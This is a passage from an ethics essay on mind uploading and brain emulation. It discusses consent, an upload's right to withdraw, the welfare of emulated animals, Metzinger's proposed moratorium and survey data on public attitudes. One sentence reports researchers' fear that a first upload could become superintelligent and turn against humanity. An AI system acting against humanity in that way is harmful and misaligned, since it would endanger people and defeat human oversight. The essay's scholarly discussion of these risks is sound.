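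Non-destructive scanning, if it becomes possible, would remove the need to give up a biological life. But on most accounts of identity, the upload wouldn't be the person who was scanned. Choosing to be scanned would then be more like deciding whether to have a child, and the last column of the table would matter more than the middle one. Agar objects to making such copies for a different reason. He expects uploads to keep getting more intelligent and powerful while biological people stay much the same, and doubts that the two could live together on fair terms for long.

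### Consenting for the upload

Ruth can agree to lose her body, but her consent covers the upload's experiences only if the upload is Ruth. If it is someone else, she is like a parent deciding whether to have a child. Parents may accept ordinary risks on behalf of a future child, but few people would think it right to conceive a child with a one-in-five chance of decades of agony. Since Ruth can't be sure the upload would be her, she should go ahead only if she could justify imposing the risk on someone else.

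Informed consent also requires knowing the risks. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) discuss how to choose the first person to upload, and admit that nobody could give volunteers a complete list of them. They suggest a long training period, like the year-long course NASA gave its early astronauts, so that people with doubts could withdraw before the procedure. They would also exclude the research team and their families, who might feel pressured to volunteer.

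Their ideal volunteer is between 21 and 65, mentally in their prime, and long satisfied with life. They want such a person mainly because they expect the first upload to become superintelligent and fear that it might turn against humanity. A contented volunteer may also be less likely to become a distressed upload. But if the scan is destructive, happy people in their prime have the most to lose and dying people the least, though the dying may be desperate enough to agree to anything.

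### Changing one's mind

Feygin and colleagues compare a volunteer for uploading to the people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project and couldn't later remove their sequences from the public database. They worry that a volunteer might regret being uploaded but be unable to reverse it, because ethical rules might forbid switching the emulation off. They ask whether the volunteer should be able to withdraw an upload that is already running.

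A volunteer should be able to have the file of their scanned brain erased before anyone runs it. Once the upload is awake, it may want to live. If the volunteer survived a non-destructive scan and came to hate the idea of having a copy, that regret wouldn't give them a right to have the copy killed.

The upload itself needs a right to withdraw. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, lets participants leave a study whenever they like. Feygin and colleagues think the Declaration would also cover research on the emulation, insofar as the emulation is "identifiable human data". But that would protect Ruth rather than the upload, because she would decide how researchers could use data about her. If the upload can feel, it should count as a participant and decide for itself.

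An upload can't withdraw from a study as fully as a patient can from a drug trial. If it was made by destructive scanning, it has no biological life to return to. It could refuse further experiments, ask to live somewhere else, or ask to be paused or deleted. The first two are real choices only if somebody pays for its computer after the study ends, so the project should set that money aside before the scan.

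The original and the upload may also want different things. Suppose Ruth expects to panic at first and tells the operator to keep the upload running for at least a year, whatever it says. After a week, the upload begs to be switched off. Some people with bipolar disorder leave similar instructions while they are well, asking for treatment that they expect to refuse later. Ruth's instruction is easier to defend if the upload is Ruth, since otherwise she is deciding for someone else. The operator could pause the upload and wake it briefly to offer any new treatment.

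Sandberg described a harder case to Live Science, in which an uploaded scientist volunteers for an extremely painful or lethal experiment, knowing that the copy that undergoes it will be deleted and replaced from a backup. Current rules forbid some experiments even on oneself. The scientist might answer that nobody will be left with an injury or a bad memory. But the copy would still suffer during the experiment and might change its mind after the first minute, so it should at least be able to stop.

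### Rules for research on emulations

Researchers will probably emulate animals long before they emulate people, and an emulated mouse can't consent. Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, researchers should assume it may feel what a real mouse feels. If it would be cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, they should treat pinching the simulated tail as cruel too.

In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says that an emulation should be treated like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". Internal activity that looked nothing like the animal's would count as such evidence, because it would mean the model was poor. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation was not conscious, though he finds that case more worrying because the model would be closer to a real brain.

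Sandberg's reason for the rule is that it is better to be safe than sorry. Even if there is only a 5% chance that an emulated mouse can feel, a precaution is worthwhile if the suffering it would prevent is more than 20 times as bad as the burden it imposes. Leaving out a pain signal is almost no burden, so the rule is easy to accept there, but it is more demanding when it requires someone to keep thousands of damaged emulations running for years.

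Sandberg recommends giving emulated animals "virtual painkillers", which could work better than real ones because researchers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. He also wants the animals to have a good quality of life, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, which suggests that researchers may have to improve virtual worlds that turn out to be too boring.

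Ars Technica argues that anyone who knows enough to create a brain that suffers should also know enough to bypass its pain centres. But Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap says builders needn't understand the whole brain to copy it. Builders could probably block signals from a simulated tail, since the nerves involved are well known. Fear, boredom and air hunger would be harder to remove. Painkillers also change how an animal behaves, so they would spoil some experiments, including most research on pain.

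Access Monitor Prevent is stricter, since it would rule out creating any advanced system without a suitable connection to a normally functioning human. In 2010, the Gizmodo writer proposed rights for human emulations that include protection from unwanted shutdown, experiments and editing, as well as the right to conceal their mental states. Uploads would also have full access to their own source code, which would help them check what an operator had done to them but might be dangerous for a depressed upload that could edit its own mood.

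### The benefits people expect

The expected medical benefits include testing treatments on emulated animals instead of live ones and studying brain disease in models where researchers could observe every neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention advances in brain–computer interfaces, large economic effects from copyable brains, and personal benefits such as backup copies and "digital immortality". Sandberg suggests to Ars Technica that uploads would suit space exploration and might survive a catastrophe that killed all biological people.

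The medical case for emulation faces a dilemma because an emulated mouse is useful for studying pain only if it responds to pain as a mouse does, and the more closely it does so, the more reason there is to think it suffers. Emulated mice might still be an improvement on live ones, since researchers could stop an experiment at once or reuse a saved file instead of breeding more animals. However, Gizmodo reports Sandberg's point that developing an accurate emulation would probably require experiments on living animals. Many other medical benefits could come from models of small pieces of brain, which are much less likely to feel anything.

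Uploading extends the original person's life only if the upload is that person. Other benefits don't depend on identity. A family might be glad to have someone who remembered and loved them, even if the upload turned out to be a different person. But it would be wrong to create the upload just to comfort the family if its own life was likely to be bad.

### A moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to prevent machines from suffering by not creating conscious ones. In 2003 he compared the first conscious machines to human infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental disabilities. No ethics committee would approve creating such children for research. Gizmodo quotes him as arguing that the machines would have similar deficits and would feel them, but that nobody would represent them on the committee. The comparison fits early uploads well, since they are likely to be faulty,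 and they might also remember having been healthy.

In 2021 Metzinger called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The online essay *The problem of artificial suffering* explains his fear of a second "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in unpleasant experience. Evolution caused the first when it produced complex animals. Software could cause the second far more quickly, because anyone with a file and enough computers could copy a suffering mind a million times.

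A ban on running emulations needn't stop all the work that leads to them. Mapping or preserving a dead brain doesn't create anyone who could suffer, so governments could allow both and still forbid anyone to run an emulation of a whole mammalian brain. Dying people could have their brains preserved while the ban lasted. But some of those brains might never be revived, and the ban might slow medical research. Finished scans might also accumulate, so that a great many uploads could start running as soon as the ban ended.

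Enforcing a ban could be difficult. Early emulations would need enormous computers, which are hard to hide, but the necessary hardware might become cheap. If only careful groups obeyed the ban, careless ones would make the first uploads. This is a reason to monitor the supply of brain scans and large computers, but a ban could still help while few groups were able to break it.

Sandberg told Live Science that we have to build emulations to make progress on whether software can suffer, because we could then ask an emulated human. But a faithful copy would give the same answer as the original person whether or not it could feel. Building one could help with other questions, such as which simulated bodies uploads complain about. Those answers matter if uploads can feel, but in that case the first ones might suffer during the research.

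Suppose the first ten uploads each have a 50% chance of lasting distress, and the lessons from them reduce the chance to 5% for the next thousand. We can leave out q, since a society should care about the uploads whoever they are. Using the figures from the worked example, the expected value is −120 for each early upload and +42 for each later one, giving totals of −1,200 and +42,000. The research looks well worth doing if we simply add these up, but doctors may not ruin ten people's lives to benefit a thousand others, and it is doubtful whether anyone could consent on behalf of the ten.

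There might also be many more than ten. The ethical problems Carboncopies lists for the field include discarding imperfect emulations while looking for the best model. A team that couldn't measure the strength of each synapse might try thousands of settings and run a slightly different person with each. A good policy would limit how much of a brain a team could run, and for how long, until the team had shown that smaller tests worked.

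Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, reviews the technical prospects, questions about consciousness and identity, and the likely effects on society. He concludes that whether we should move towards uploading "remains as unclear as ever". That is fair for the technology as a whole, but some smaller decisions are easier. For example, preserving a consenting person's brain after death does little harm, and running a human emulation today would be reckless.

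### What the public thinks

People who don't expect an afterlife are more likely to approve of uploading. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave 1,007 people a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as that he had acted morally.

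| Belief about life after death | Participants | Average approval (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is some form of it | 340 | 3.91 |

All three averages are close to the middle of the scale, so none of the groups was strongly for or against what he did. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved slightly less, but this feeling explained under 4% of the variation in approval. About two thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, so a more religious public might be less favourable. Participants also read in the story that the scientist wakes up, which removes the doubt that worries Agar most.

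In earlier studies, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who were anxious about death and those who liked science fiction approved more of uploading. Religious people approved less in an American sample, but not in a Finnish one. If the people most afraid of death are also the most eager to upload, many of the first uploads may be anxious people, and a faithful copy would keep the anxiety.

Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 people whether they would upload if their bodies were dying, and 38% said yes. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said yes and almost twice as many said no. With samples this small, the difference between the surveys could be due to chance, so it may not reflect a shift in favour of uploading. The later group had also just spent about 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters,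 using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*.

Most of the 128 respondents said they would be troubled by no longer being strictly human, but most also thought an uploaded life would be worth living. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. While over a third would choose to live forever, 41% preferred a fixed extension whose length they could set, often because they wanted to decide when to die.

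Thornton and colleagues also asked participants to rank the three most appealing features of uploading and the three most worrying, and gave three points to each first choice, two to each second and one to each third. Being there for loved ones after death was easily the most appealing feature, with 165 points. The greatest worry was mental abuse or torture, with 95 points, followed by life losing its meaning, with 71. The need for sensory input came last with 9 points, perhaps because both characters participants had watched could see, hear and move.
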